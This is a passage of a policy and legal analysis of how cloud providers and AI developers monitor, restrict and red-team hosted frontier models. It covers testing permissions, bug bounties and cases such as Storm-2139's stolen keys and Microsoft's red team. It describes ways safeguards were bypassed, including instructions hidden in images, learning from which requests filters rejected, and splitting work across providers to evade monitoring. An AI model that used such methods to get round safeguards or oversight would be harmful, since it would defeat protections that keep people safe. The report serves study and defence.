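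AWS describes the human review in two slightly different ways. Under its abuse-detection guide, a person may see only content that a classifier has flagged, while under its data-retention guide AWS "may" review any request for Fable 5. The narrower version appears in the later copy and is probably closer to actual practice, but a lawyer would still plan for the broader one.

The change made Bedrock more acceptable to customers, but it may have weakened monitoring. AWS can compare accounts on Bedrock and Anthropic can do so on its own services, so an attacker who divides work between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Claude.ai leaves part of the evidence with each company. AWS rules out sharing prompts and answers with model developers, though it might still be able to warn Anthropic about a suspicious account.

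Google's terms are less clear. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google Cloud, but on a page from late November 2026, Google Cloud still told customers they "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic" to use Fable 5. That sentence may be left over from June, when AWS had a similar rule. A hospital choosing between the two clouds would want written confirmation of whether its data stays in Google Cloud.

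Where Anthropic holds the data itself, it says its staff can't read conversations by default. If an automated system flags something, one of a few approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records each review. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep some. OpenAI's rule on Bedrock is much lighter. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged.

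In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise for customers with strict privacy duties. A company will be able to store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will scan the data and send any warnings to the company's security team, with no human review at Anthropic. More than 100 customers helped with the design, including several of the largest US banks. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no data retention, on Bedrock until the end of 2026.

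Sending the warning to the company should work well against a stolen login or a rogue employee, because the company wants to stop them. It would fail if the company were a front for the attacker, so Anthropic has to choose carefully who is eligible, and it keeps the right to withdraw the arrangement.

### What a provider can refuse

Most simply, a provider can decide when its customers get a model. Fable 5 reached Bedrock on its release day, but only in Virginia and Stockholm. AWS gave accounts access gradually, depending partly on how much they already used Bedrock. That same day, customers of the Anthropic-run platform on AWS could use the model in North and South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. By November, Claude was available on Bedrock in 27 regions.

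Providers also vet customers for models that could do more damage. Google limits one of its own security models, Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, to defensive work it has approved in advance, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). For Fable and other models it classes as "Advanced AI", Google only asks someone authorized to bind the customer to accept a safety addendum once per project.

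A cloud provider's main sanction is suspension. If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the account to ask for an explanation. It may cut off a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply, so a company could lose access to Bedrock because nobody checks that address. Google's terms go further, letting it end a customer's access to Google Cloud services as well as to its AI platform, which could take down a company's website and databases along with its chatbot.

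A customer's administrator can forbid human review across the whole organisation, which makes Fable 5 unavailable to everyone in it.

A developer's power to stop a model depends on who runs the model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. On Foundry, where Anthropic runs both models, it could presumably have shut them off itself. AWS could also remove a model on its own, although that might break its contract with the developer.

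### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

A 2025 case shows how much a provider can find out without opening a customer's files, though it involved storage and AI services on Azure rather than a particular frontier model. On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review.

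On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). He said the reviewers had never looked at the customer's content and had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and the amount of Azure storage it was using in the Netherlands.

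From records like these, a provider can learn who a customer is, what it buys, how much and where. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites the Guardian's figure of 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Dutch servers. A bill for that much storage would not show whether the files were phone calls or satellite pictures.

Smith more or less conceded this when he thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments. The accusation came from people who knew what was in the files, and the business records helped confirm it. In May 2025, after an earlier internal review, Microsoft had said it believed it had kept its commitments in Israel and Gaza.

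Some Microsoft employees may also have known more than the company did. A later investigation examined whether staff at Microsoft Israel had fully informed headquarters about the unit's use of Azure, according to unnamed sources in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. The head of the Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026. The Decoder (2026) reported that Microsoft afterwards tightened its rules for conflict zones. Around the same time, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings.

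The cut-off may have achieved little. Israeli military officials told the press that the unit had expected it and backed up its data, and that the cut-off had not damaged operations. They had good reason to play it down, but their account is plausible because moving files to another cloud is routine. A customer cut off from a closed AI model would be worse off, because it could save its old conversations but not the model's weights.

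### Making the cloud a checkpoint for governments

Microsoft acted under its own terms, after a newspaper story, but several researchers want governments to give cloud providers a regular, legally defined role in overseeing AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest proposal. Under it, a provider would secure the AI systems on its machines, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, check that those customers are doing what they claim, and cut off customers who break the law.

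They argue that a provider can do much of this without reading confidential data. Training a large model ties up thousands of chips for weeks, all exchanging data over very fast connections. Serving a model uses smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. A provider can often tell the two apart from the outside, and it can estimate the size of a training run from its own records:

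total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations. This customer would take about 290 days to reach that threshold, or about 29 days with 100,000 chips. The provider knows the number of chips and hours from the bill, so it mainly has to estimate how efficiently the customer uses the chips.

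In an earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks must. The requirement would apply only to customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. They point out that renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips does, because a provider can suspend access at any time.

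The United States came closest to trying this in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The department took comments on the rule until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The training reports were based on Biden's order, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. A final rule could therefore still require identity checks but would need new authority to require training reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* remains an academic proposal.

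Even if the proposed rule had been made final, it would probably not have covered most users of hosted models. It applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, and somebody who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock is using software that Amazon chose and installed. In June 2026 the US government was worried about who was using a powerful model, but the proposal was about who trains them.

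Identity checks on accounts would not have shown Anthropic its users' nationality that month either. With a verified account, the provider knows that the customer is, say, an insurance company in Ohio, but not which employee is typing or what passport they hold.

#### Privacy

Customers may not want a cloud provider telling a government who they are and what they are building. Heim and colleagues answer that a reporting scheme can stay narrow by ignoring customers below a high threshold and using information the provider mostly already has. This is a good answer for large training runs, since few companies rent 10,000 chips at once.

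An attacker might need to send a hosted model only a few hundred of the billions of prompts a provider handles, and the bill would look like any other customer's. To detect the attack, someone has to examine the prompts themselves, at least by machine. Anthropic's customers objected when the developer did this, and many of them would probably object more if a government did.

#### Evasion

A determined customer can rent through a front company, divide the work among several clouds, use a provider in a country without such rules, or buy its own chips. Heim and colleagues accept that international cooperation would be essential. Dividing a training run slows it down because chips in different places exchange data far more slowly, although better methods for training across sites could reduce the delay.

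Someone who only wants to use a model can evade a cloud provider's checks more easily. A thief who steals an employee's password gets past any identity check the employer has already passed. If someone runs an open-weights model privately, no provider handles their prompts. Checks at the big cloud providers would therefore be most useful against misuse of the best closed models, for as long as those models stay well ahead of the open ones.

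#### Concentrated power

A few cloud providers would both collect information about AI developers and have the power to cut them off, while competing with them. Amazon, for instance, might have to report on how Anthropic trains its next model. Heim and colleagues would limit what providers see, but even the size and timing of a rival's training run are commercially useful.

Supporters can reply that providers have this power anyway. Microsoft decided for itself what counted as mass surveillance, on evidence it hasn't published in full. A law could at least define the offence and require notice to the customer. Discussing the Israeli case, Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, argues that companies should publish clear policies on when they will cut off a customer. He also suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

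Berger also sees a risk in this, because a provider can act as a check on a security agency only if the agency doesn't control it. If a government could order a cloud company to drop a customer on national security grounds, the customer would need a court willing to overrule the order, and he notes that courts tend to defer to governments in such cases.

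## How a provider's researchers may test a hosted model, and who permits it

Amazon runs the machines behind Claude on Bedrock, but that doesn't automatically entitle its security staff to attack Claude's safeguards. They may need permission from Anthropic as well as Amazon, and what they can learn depends on their kind of access.

### Five levels of access

#### An ordinary customer account

The most limited access is a customer account. The tester sends prompts and reads the answers, as a criminal with an account could, so any jailbreak they find works against the real product. Anthropic notifies users when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, which helps a tester tell a block from a refusal by the model itself.

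A tester with a customer account can also measure how often a known technique gets past the safeguards. If the safeguards block all 300 of a tester's attempts, the true success rate is probably below 1%, because at a 1% rate there would be only about a 5% chance that every attempt failed (0.99³⁰⁰). On June 30, Anthropic claimed that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Amazon could have checked this from a customer account. The result would not cover techniques that nobody has tried.

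The tester can't easily tell how much of the model's ability a jailbreak has released. If Fable 5 finds one bug in a piece of code, it might have found ten without its safeguards. The tester also can't tell whether Anthropic noticed the attempt, because Anthropic does some of its monitoring afterwards.

#### Early access

Early access lets a tester try a model or its safeguards before release, while the developer still has time to fix problems. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic challenged researchers to break classifiers it had not yet deployed. Early testers may miss problems in the final product, because the developer can change the model or its classifiers before launch. They also have only a few weeks to test, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

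Fable 5 reached Bedrock on its release day, so AWS must have had the software earlier. Outsiders don't know whether Amazon's security researchers could test it before the release.

#### A version with fewer safeguards

Testing a version with fewer safeguards gives a better idea of what the underlying model can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a tester with access to both could compare them on the same code. If Mythos 5 found twenty flaws and a jailbroken Fable 5 found three, the jailbreak would have unlocked only part of the model's ability to find flaws.

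Testing Mythos 5 alone reveals little about how well Fable 5's safeguards work. It may also understate the model's full ability, since Mythos 5 still has some safeguards.

#### Service logs

Service logs record customers' prompts and the model's answers. A security team can use them to check whether anyone is already using a jailbreak, which its own test prompts can't reveal. But AWS's logs don't cover Google Cloud or Claude.ai, and its reviewers look mainly at conversations that a classifier has flagged, so they could easily miss a jailbreak that the classifiers miss.

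Customers accepted storage and possible human review of their conversations as a condition of using Fable 5. A researcher who searched those conversations for new ways to attack Claude would be using them for a different purpose and would need a separate justification.

#### The weights

A tester who had the weights could run the model privately without classifiers or limits on the number of attempts, retrain it to stop declining requests, or study the calculations inside it. Such testing is the best way to estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. It would reveal less about the hosted service, where classifiers, access limits and monitoring operate outside the model.

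AWS stores a working copy of Claude, which Anthropic delivered so that AWS could serve Bedrock customers. Having the copy doesn't give Amazon's researchers permission to experiment on it.

More access is not always better, because a customer account is the most realistic way to find out whether a stranger can get past Fable 5's safeguards.

### What the contracts may allow

The most obvious place for Anthropic to give Amazon permission to test Claude is their contract. Anthropic redacted parts of the cloud contracts it published, and much of what the two companies have agreed about security remains private. Outsiders don't know whether Amazon's staff may try to jailbreak Claude, which accounts they would have to use, or whether they may use logs or model weights in their tests. It is also not publicly known whether Amazon must report its findings to Anthropic before telling anyone else.

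These gaps make it hard to judge what Amazon did in June. If the contract authorises Amazon's security team to jailbreak Claude, the team has permission that other customers lack. If the contract doesn't mention testing, the team probably has to follow the same rules as everyone else.

Microsoft and OpenAI went further than a testing clause by setting up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft therefore had a say in whether a model was ready, as well as the chance to test it.

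In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval. Microsoft initially denied this, then confirmed it.

It is unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft and OpenAI created it while their partnership was exclusive. Amazon and Google now host OpenAI's models too, and neither belongs to the board. If Microsoft could still delay a release through the board, it would have power over a product its two main rivals also sell.

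### Anthropic's usage policy

Without a special agreement, a tester has to follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including through a cloud provider, so an Amazon researcher with a Bedrock account is subject to the same rules as other users. Anthropic forbids users to intentionally bypass its guardrails, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy what counts as authorisation. A signed letter would count, but an encouraging email from an Anthropic engineer might not.

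The policy also has an exception for security research. It lets people use Claude to test systems they own or operate, systems whose owner has given permission, and systems covered by a bug bounty. The exception applies only to Anthropic's rules on breaking into computers and networks. The ban on jailbreaking is under a separate heading, platform abuse, which has no exception for security research. AWS operates Bedrock, so an Amazon lawyer might argue that Claude on Bedrock is a system AWS operates, but the exception still wouldn't cover jailbreaking it.

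If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. The company says that triggering a safeguard isn't in itself a violation, which should reassure programmers whose harmless requests the classifiers block.

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, says this version took effect on November 12, 2026 (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*), so it wasn't in force when Amazon tested Fable 5 in June. The earlier version, which ConductAtlas dates to September 2025 (*Anthropic Usage Policy*), also covered people who used Claude through authorised resellers, and it probably contained a similar ban on jailbreaking.

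### Fewer safeguards for verified security teams

Security professionals can ask Anthropic to relax some of Claude's safeguards for their work. Until August 2026, approved organisations could get relaxed safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since October 6, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos models.

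| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

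Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. An in-house red team must show that its company has a real security programme and that its members have relevant certificates or past work. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

Anthropic relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved teams so that they can examine other systems, but the whole Usage Policy still applies to them. Amazon's security teams could probably qualify, but approval wouldn't settle whether they may test Claude itself. For example, a bank's red team could use Claude to attack the bank's own payment system, but would need separate permission to look for ways past Claude's classifiers.

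Bedrock customers have the most trouble joining this programme. Anthropic normally requires human review of the programme's automated safety warnings, and says Bedrock doesn't support this yet. AWS's documentation does describe human review of flagged Fable 5 conversations, so Anthropic may mean review that its own staff can take part in. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from the data-retention rule.

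### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws under published rules. It lets a company authorise testing by people it has never met. Anthropic runs at least three, all through HackerOne, which manages such programmes.

Anthropic's general bug bounty covers flaws in its code and infrastructure. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them by email.

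Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers jailbreaks. Researchers apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to Anthropic's latest model with its current classifiers, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak has to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. A jailbreak that makes Claude find software flaws would therefore probably earn nothing.

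After the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. None of its earlier bounties clearly covered the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found a few weeks before.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic invited people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail to reproduce them. This isn't quite permission to look for jailbreaks, although Anthropic would find it hard to justify punishing someone for reporting one.

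### Project Glasswing

Amazon and Microsoft also had access to Anthropic's strongest models through its *Project Glasswing* (2026). On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the public. The project had eleven launch partners, including AWS, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

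Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if divided evenly. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Amazon's Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Foundry, so those three companies could host it for other partners while using it themselves.

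Partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Amazon, for instance, could test the software that runs its cloud or simulate a break-in to its own network. Anthropic's announcement didn't invite partners to test Claude's safeguards. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on June 2, it listed safety testers among the groups it wanted to include later (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), which suggests that they hadn't been a priority.

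Partners at first had to keep much of what they learned confidential. They had asked for this, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Partners could then share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, government agencies and the press, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms.

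Fable 5 came out three weeks later. If Amazon had used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in banking software, it could have told the US Treasury about it under the new terms. It's much less clear whether those terms covered a jailbreak of Fable 5, because Fable 5 was a public product and Amazon didn't need Glasswing to use it.

Since October, Anthropic has been moving Glasswing members to the Specialized Access tier. If the usual limit of 25 users applies to them, only a small part of Amazon's security staff will have that access.

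### The provider's rules and government requests

The big cloud providers' own testing rules have for years let customers attack the servers and databases they rent, often without asking first, as long as they leave other customers' systems alone. These rules suit software that the customer controls, but they are harder to apply to a hosted model, because the developer built it, the provider may run it, and many customers share it.

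Amazon can authorise its own researchers to use its machines and decide which employees may open its logs. It can't waive Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking without Anthropic's agreement, so a researcher who tests Claude on Bedrock may need permission from both companies.

Governments have mostly tested Anthropic's models by agreement. Anthropic says in its *Voluntary Commitments* that it has worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. At the end of June, Anthropic promised selected US agencies more early access to its models and their safeguards, with help from some of its technical staff.

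A government could also ask Amazon to test a model that it hosts. But a request isn't a legal order, and it wouldn't release Amazon from its promises to Anthropic. A request also probably doesn't explain the tests in June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers already had the jailbreak when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else.

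### Why independent researchers take more risk

If a graduate student sends Fable 5 the same prompts from a personal account and Anthropic closes that account, the student's project may end, because Anthropic also forbids using another account to evade a ban. Losing one test account would hardly affect Amazon, and Anthropic has good reasons to avoid a dispute with Amazon, which supplies so many of its chips.

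Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies deter safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the accounts of independent researchers who expose flaws.

Researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, which allows criminal charges and, in some cases, private lawsuits. They seem unlikely to be prosecuted for typing unusual prompts into their own accounts. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to access information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the law for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reports.

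Researchers still face some legal risk. The Justice Department's policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. It's also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw when it produces a harmful answer but no stolen data.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, and colleagues proposed that developers give researchers a "safe harbour". Developers would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. They would also protect those researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualified and by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

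Protecting accounts probably matters more day to day, since closing an account is much easier than suing its owner. It is also harder for a company to promise, because criminals can call themselves researchers. Checking researchers in advance would help, but it would take time and could exclude capable people who don't belong to a recognised institution.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. That year, Longpre and a larger group also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that covered more than conventional security bugs, and a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected, since one jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

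Protection has improved since then, though unevenly. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard terms that companies can adopt to authorise AI testing and protect testers. Anthropic promises in its general bounty not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who qualifies. Because that bounty excludes jailbreaks, the promise may not protect people who look for them. The promise also wouldn't bind Amazon if somebody tested Claude on Bedrock.

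Individual researchers can now join the Cyber Verification Program as well, but only at its lowest tier, and it doesn't authorise them to jailbreak Claude.

A provider's researchers give up some freedom in return for better protection. Their employer can usually decide whether they publish and whom they tell. An independent researcher can publish more easily, unless she has joined Anthropic's Model Safety bounty. Participants can't reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after it has been fixed.

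### An engineer with an ordinary account

Suppose an engineer on Amazon's security team, who hasn't been asked to test Claude, is using Fable 5 through an ordinary Bedrock account to debug some code. She phrases a request oddly and gets an answer that the safeguards should have blocked.

She probably hasn't broken the Usage Policy yet, because Anthropic bans only intentional attempts to get past its guardrails. If she repeats the request to see whether the trick works, she is jailbreaking the model on purpose and needs Anthropic's authorisation. Neither the exception for security research nor membership of the Cyber Verification Program would clearly help her.

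She may have authorisation without knowing it. Amazon's contract with Anthropic might cover everyone on her team, or only a few named researchers using special accounts. The bounty for Fable 5 might also authorise her, depending on its detailed rules. Anthropic's general bounty requires each submitter to be the work's rightful author and to grant Anthropic full rights to use the report. If the Fable 5 bounty has the same conditions, she may need Amazon's consent, because it probably owns what she discovers at work.

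Amazon would have to decide whether she could investigate further, for example by searching customers' stored conversations for the same trick or testing the copy of the model that AWS keeps for Bedrock. An ordinary customer can do neither, so permission to send prompts wouldn't cover either. Even if her staff login gave her access to those systems, she would need approval to use them for research.

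A provider's researcher is unlikely to face criminal charges if she uses her own account, takes nobody's data and stops once she has confirmed the problem. Anthropic could more plausibly accuse her of breaking its terms, although it would then be punishing someone for finding a flaw it wanted to fix.

The public evidence doesn't show how closely her case resembles what happened in June. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon researchers were deliberately stress-testing Fable 5 and that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, but they don't say which accounts the researchers used or who had approved the work. In its account of June 30, Anthropic didn't complain of unauthorised testing, and it thanked the researchers who had helped it restore the models. Amazon therefore probably had permission, or Anthropic didn't mind. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it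 a reason not to accuse one of its largest investors.

The engineer's safest course is to stop after the first surprising answer and ask Anthropic in writing before she tries again. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* gives similar advice to researchers who are unsure whether something is allowed. But she would then have only one example to send, and couldn't tell Anthropic whether the trick works reliably.

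## What provider security teams had found before June 2026

In most of the work they published before June 2026, provider security teams attacked their own company's products, tracked hackers who used AI services, or looked for customers who seemed to be copying a model. This work didn't raise the engineer's problem of permission. Its best-documented cases come from Microsoft.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

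Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. These included models served from the cloud and applications built around a model, such as an assistant that summarises a user's email.

The team starts with a harm and works backwards. For an email assistant, the harm might be a stranger getting hold of private messages. The testers choose a type of person to imitate, look for a weakness that would let that person cause the harm, and record the steps so others can repeat them. The person they imitate doesn't have to be malicious. In some operations the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond.

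Microsoft's testers found that simple methods worked surprisingly well. Their handwritten prompts often worked as well as or better than the jailbreaks many academic researchers compute from a model's weights, which most commercial services don't expose. One model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were inside a picture. In another operation, the weakness was an outdated component in a video-processing application, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The application's engineers updated and isolated the component.

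Some of a model's strengths also make it easier to attack. When the team tested Microsoft's own Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may make them more likely to follow a jailbreak.

The team built a tool called PyRIT that generates variations of a prompt, sends them and scores the answers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating it helps the testers estimate how often the model fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust automatic scoring for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. For medicine, cybersecurity and weapons they rely on human experts, because models are less reliable at judging whether a dangerous-looking answer would work.

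Microsoft doesn't expect to finish securing its models. In theory, if a model has any chance of giving a certain answer, some sufficiently long prompt will produce it. The company therefore tries to make attacks take more effort than they are worth by repeating rounds of testing and repair, as it did with Phi-3.

The paper covers the red team's methods in more detail than its results. Bullwinkel and colleagues name few of the products, and they don't give the total number of weaknesses they found or how many Microsoft fixed. They explain that the red team only identifies risks, while product teams develop the remedies. Both work for Microsoft, so a finding can stay inside the company until someone has dealt with it. By contrast, when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, the people who could repair them worked at another company, Anthropic.

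### State-linked hackers who used OpenAI's models

A red team finds out what an attacker could do, but a provider has to recognise attackers among its own or its partner's customers to find out what they are actually doing.

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five groups linked to governments had used OpenAI's models. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024) explains that Microsoft was by then tracking more than 300 hacking groups, about 160 of them state actors. Microsoft's analysts knew some of the computers and online identities these groups used, and they passed what they had observed to OpenAI, which could then look for the same groups on its own service.

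| Microsoft's name for the group | Linked to | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellites and radar, basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea, drafting deceptive messages, reading about known vulnerabilities |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Deceptive emails, programming help, avoiding detection |
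| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Scripts, translation, learning about security tools |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies and public figures, fixing code, translation |

The requests mattered because Microsoft recognised who was making them. Most would look innocent from an unknown user, since students also ask about satellite communications and office workers also ask for translations.

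The two companies found no significant attacks that used the models and no especially new techniques. When Salmon Typhoon asked for code that seemed to have a malicious purpose, the model declined. According to SecureWorld (2024), OpenAI judged that the models added little to what hackers could do with other tools. That judgement applies to the models of 2023, which were far weaker than Fable 5.

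The companies disabled the accounts. They didn't publish enough for outsiders to check who was behind them, so confidence in the identifications depends mostly on Microsoft's reputation for tracking such groups.

Microsoft also announced that if it detects one of the groups it tracks using another company's AI service, it will promptly notify that company and share the relevant data. The company can then verify the finding and act under its own policies. This rule applies to known attackers and doesn't cover what a Microsoft researcher should do after finding a jailbreak in a partner's model.

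### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using other people's API keys to make prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI Service. Anyone who has an API key can use the model at the owner's expense. Microsoft concluded that a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, states that the company doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group collected exposed customer credentials from public websites, so at least some of the keys were publicly available. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code they publish.

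Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. The creators built the tools, and the providers adapted them and supplied access, often at several price levels. The users made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The tools disguised the users' requests as ordinary traffic from the customers whose keys the group had. They also reported which requests Microsoft's filters had rejected, which helped the group learn to get around the filters.

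Microsoft revoked the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. After the court papers became public in January, suspected members started to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was anonymous and had a grudge, which makes the figure less reliable.

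On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft was preparing referrals to American and foreign police.

Much of this account is still only Microsoft's side of a lawsuit. The court's early orders let the company disrupt the network but weren't a verdict on the defendants.

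One of Microsoft's claims was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also worries independent researchers. The law fits this case much better than it fits independent research, because someone who breaks in with a stolen key has no right to use the service at all.

A customer could have noticed odd charges on its own bill, but only Microsoft could have compared traffic from several customers and seen that the thefts belonged to one operation. Azure stored prompts and images for up to 30 days unless Microsoft had approved a customer's request to turn off abuse monitoring. Microsoft staff could review what the automated checks flagged. Microsoft doesn't say in the complaint which check first exposed the group.

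Even Microsoft saw only part of the operation. It alleges that one defendant's software used apparently stolen Google keys, that others could reach AI services from several more companies, and that the group saved its images on a computer at AWS. Google and Amazon may therefore have held evidence that Microsoft could not see.

### Suspected copying by people linked to DeepSeek

A customer can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing a key or getting a harmful answer, by training a new model on the closed model's answers. This is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model can break the competitor's terms. The copier needs a very large number of answers but not the model's weights, and the traffic can look like that of a busy legitimate customer.

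In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said matched or beat leading American ones on several tests at a fraction of the cost. Technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in value in a day. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. Microsoft had notified OpenAI, and both companies were investigating.

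For DeepSeek to have copied OpenAI's model, three things would have to be true:

- Somebody extracted an unusual amount of data. Microsoft or OpenAI could probably establish this from service records.
- Those people worked for or with DeepSeek. Account details, payments and network addresses can support this, but a careful customer can disguise all of them.
- DeepSeek trained R1 on what they took. To show this, an investigator would need to see DeepSeek's training data, or find signs in R1's behaviour that have no other good explanation.

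Bloomberg's sources were confident only about the first. They said the researchers believed the people "may be linked" to DeepSeek, and that the purpose of the extraction was still being investigated. Microsoft declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further, claiming on television that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he didn't describe it. In response, OpenAI confirmed only that it was reviewing "indications" of this.

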